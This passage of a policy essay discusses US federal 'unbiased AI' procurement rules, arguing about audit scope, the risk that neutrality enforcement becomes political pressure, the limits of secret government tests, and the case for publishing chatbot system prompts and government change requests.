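None of the commitments that Duball and Stan describe mentions system prompts. An auditor could interpret "alignment" broadly enough to include hidden political instructions, but a company could just as easily limit the audit to hacking and other dangerous behaviour. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest, but the question is fair because a company that chooses both the auditor and the scope can leave its prompts out.

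The standards due in January could easily specify who may edit a deployed prompt, who must approve the edit and how long the company must keep the old text. An auditor could check all three rules without judging whether the chatbot's answers are politically fair.

### When a neutrality rule becomes political pressure

If the law requires chatbots to be neutral, the officials who enforce it gain influence over what counts as neutral. Trump's order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and uses it as the example of a dogma that models must not favour. It gives no conservative example. A company that wants federal contracts could reasonably conclude that a left-leaning answer is riskier than a right-leaning one and write its prompt accordingly.

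AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) described the order as encouraging companies to censor their chatbots and compared it to China's state-driven approach. The comparison is overstated, since China regulates chatbots that serve the public, whereas the order covers only government purchases and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may not want to maintain two sets of political behaviour, so the order could also affect public chatbots. A separate system prompt for government customers would be an easy way to limit that effect.

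GSA's June draft no longer mentions DEI and refers to "ideological dogma" in general, which makes the wording fairer. However, Pullin and colleagues report that GSA could run unannounced tests and would not have to reveal its benchmarks unless it took action against the contractor. Secret tests are harder to game, but contractors might try to guess what officials want to hear. Suppose a test asks which side has committed more deadly political violence since 2016. An official who could end the contract might object to an accurate answer, as Musk did in June 2025, and the company would have a financial reason to give in.

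Enforcement is also technically difficult. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that models can give many different answers to the same prompt and have no way to determine what is factual. One bad answer therefore proves little about the model's instructions. A fair test would repeat each question many times and apply criteria that the contractor could read in advance.

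Requiring companies to disclose their prompts is less open to abuse than requiring neutral answers. An official who objects to a published prompt has to point to a particular sentence, and others can judge whether the objection is reasonable. The main danger is that a rule limited to prompts would encourage companies to steer their models through training instead, which leaves outsiders nothing to read. That is a good reason to combine disclosure with tests of the whole product.

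Companies should also publish any government request to change a prompt, alongside the edit that followed. Vought already lets US agencies ask vendors what they have changed to comply with other governments' rules, and the public has just as much reason to know what vendors have changed to satisfy the US government.
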